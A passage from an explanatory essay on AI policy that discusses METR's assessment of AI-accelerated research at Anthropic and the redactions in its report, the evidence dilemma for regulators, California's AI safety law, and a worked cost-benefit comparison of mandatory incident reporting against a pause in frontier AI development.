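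Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applied to well-specified tasks, where it is easy to tell whether the model has succeeded. The team would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redactions included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing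 power between safety and making models more capable.

Readers can still examine the evidence from benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI. Anthropic combines scores from many benchmarks into one index, and METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis of the published scores | Rate after October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
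| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

These figures suggest that progress has sped up, but they don't rule out a fairly small change. A reader who wants a firmer conclusion has to trust METR's judgement of evidence the reader can't see.

There are some good reasons to trust METR, which does not automatically agree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

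METR's independence has limits, however. It relies on AI companies for access to models, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect that access. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

The difference between Anthropic's public and private statements is the clearest sign that the access was worthwhile. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the company's data that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company thought it was to the threshold.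 Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had now met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

Anthropic would have a commercial reason to hide details of its research whether they were alarming or reassuring, so the redactions are probably little or no evidence of danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that there is a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. He may be right about the speed-up, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment also covers only capability, not goals or control.

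Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said that nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A select committee could read it in private, much as the intelligence committees read classified documents. That would protect Anthropic's secrets from its competitors, but other members of Congress would have to trust the committee's account, just as the public now has to trust METR's.

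### The evidence dilemma

Better access would help lawmakers judge the risk, but it would take time they may not have. The first International AI Safety Report, published in 2025, called this the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early on weak evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may arrive too late for any measure to work.

The case for waiting is strongest when a rule is expensive and hard to reverse. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a version of this case in September 2024, when he vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He said regulation should rest on empirical evidence, and warned that a law aimed at the largest models could create a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Early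 rules can also favour the companies that helped write them, and may be hard to repeal.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that a high standard of evidence can itself delay the gathering of evidence. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to disclose. If a government won't require disclosure until it has proof of danger, and the proof depends on disclosure, it could wait indefinitely. There is also less evidence of harms that have never happened than of familiar ones, so a government that acts only on proven harm will tend to neglect new dangers. The paper notes that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence to delay regulation.

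The historical comparison shows that people can abuse a call for evidence, but not that everyone who makes one is acting in bad faith. The argument about disclosure is stronger. In the METR assessment, for example, even a specialist group with good access couldn't publish most of its best evidence. But this argument mainly supports laws that produce information, and gives much less support to a ban or a long pause, which would need evidence about the danger itself. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for laws that produce information, including model registration, incident reporting, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protection.

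California eventually reached a compromise. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published their report in June 2025. That September he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. The delay seems to have done little harm and produced a law with wider support, although nobody could have been certain in 2024 that waiting a year would be safe.

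Congress has similar options. Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* proposes 23 measures, including incident reporting and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had backed a bill to establish the office in law. Some sceptics also support such measures. At the April roundtable, Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said of AI, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but still wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

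### A cheap measure and a costly one

The earlier break-even example showed that disagreement about the risk matters more for expensive measures than for cheap ones. A table of net benefits can also show how much could be gained or lost with each choice. The assumed loss is again $100 trillion, and the other numbers are also assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Mandatory reporting would cost $1 billion and remove 2% of the risk, because regulators would spot some problems sooner. A pause in developing the most advanced AI would cost $3 trillion and remove 30% of the risk.

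net benefit = (probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × loss) − cost

At a 5% risk, for example, reporting prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.02 × $100 trillion, or $100 billion. Subtracting the $1 billion cost leaves a net benefit of $99 billion.

| Risk of catastrophe | Net benefit of reporting | Net benefit of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +$1 billion | −$2.97 trillion |
| 5% | +$99 billion | −$1.5 trillion |
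| 20% | +$399 billion | +$3 trillion |

Reporting is worth adopting at all three levels of risk, so a legislator could vote for it without deciding who is right. The pause is worth adopting only if the risk is above 10%, so voting on it requires judging the dispute. Reporting would not be worth adopting at the lowest level of risk, however, if it were less effective. If it removed only 0.5% of a 0.1% risk, it would prevent $500 million of expected losses, which is less than it costs.

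A legislator can use the same numbers to estimate what better evidence would be worth. Suppose the legislator thinks the three estimates are equally likely to be right. Their average is about 8.4%, so the pause just fails the test. If someone established the right figure before the vote, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was 20%. In that case Congress would adopt the pause and gain $3 trillion, so the information is worth $1 trillion on average. The information would be worth nothing for the decision about reporting, because the legislator would vote the same way whatever the figure was.

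Waiting for the answer also makes a pause less effective if some of the danger arises first. If a quarter of it does and the true risk is 20%, a late pause would prevent $4.5 trillion of expected losses instead of $6 trillion. The net gain from pausing would fall from $3 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and the average value of waiting from $1 trillion to $500 billion. If half the danger arises first, waiting gains nothing. Evidence that AI research is speeding up therefore weakens the case for waiting, even if it doesn't show that the risk is high.

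In practice, nobody can discover that the true risk is 20%. The two sides in the 2023 forecasting study didn't expect even their best question to narrow the gap between them by much. The value of waiting is probably well below these figures and depends on using the time to collect evidence that could change the decision.

### What critics say the table leaves out

The assumed loss affects the result as much as the probability does. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the worst and least understood outcomes can dominate a calculation like this one. The $100 trillion in the example is roughly a year of the world's economic output, which is a very low estimate of the loss from human extinction. If the loss were $1,000 trillion, the pause would be worth adopting at any risk above 1%, and someone who put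 the risk at 5% would support it. Narayanan and Kapoor compared this problem to Pascal's wager.

Other critics object to putting any price on the loss. In *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue that cost-benefit analysis puts artificial prices on life and health and tends to ignore who gains and who loses. A pause might cost investors money and delay a medicine that patients need now, while much of the benefit would go to people not yet born. The table adds all of this into one figure. It also leaves out liberty, although a government might have to inspect private data centres to enforce a pause.

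The table also treats each measure's effect as known, although experts may disagree about that as much as about the danger. If only one country paused and its rivals carried on, the pause might remove 3% of the risk instead of 30%. If the risk were 20%, the pause would then prevent $600 billion of expected losses and cost $3 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions could increase the risk, in which case a pause would do harm at every level of risk in the table. Two legislators who both put the risk at 20% could therefore still vote differently on a pause because they disagree about its effect.
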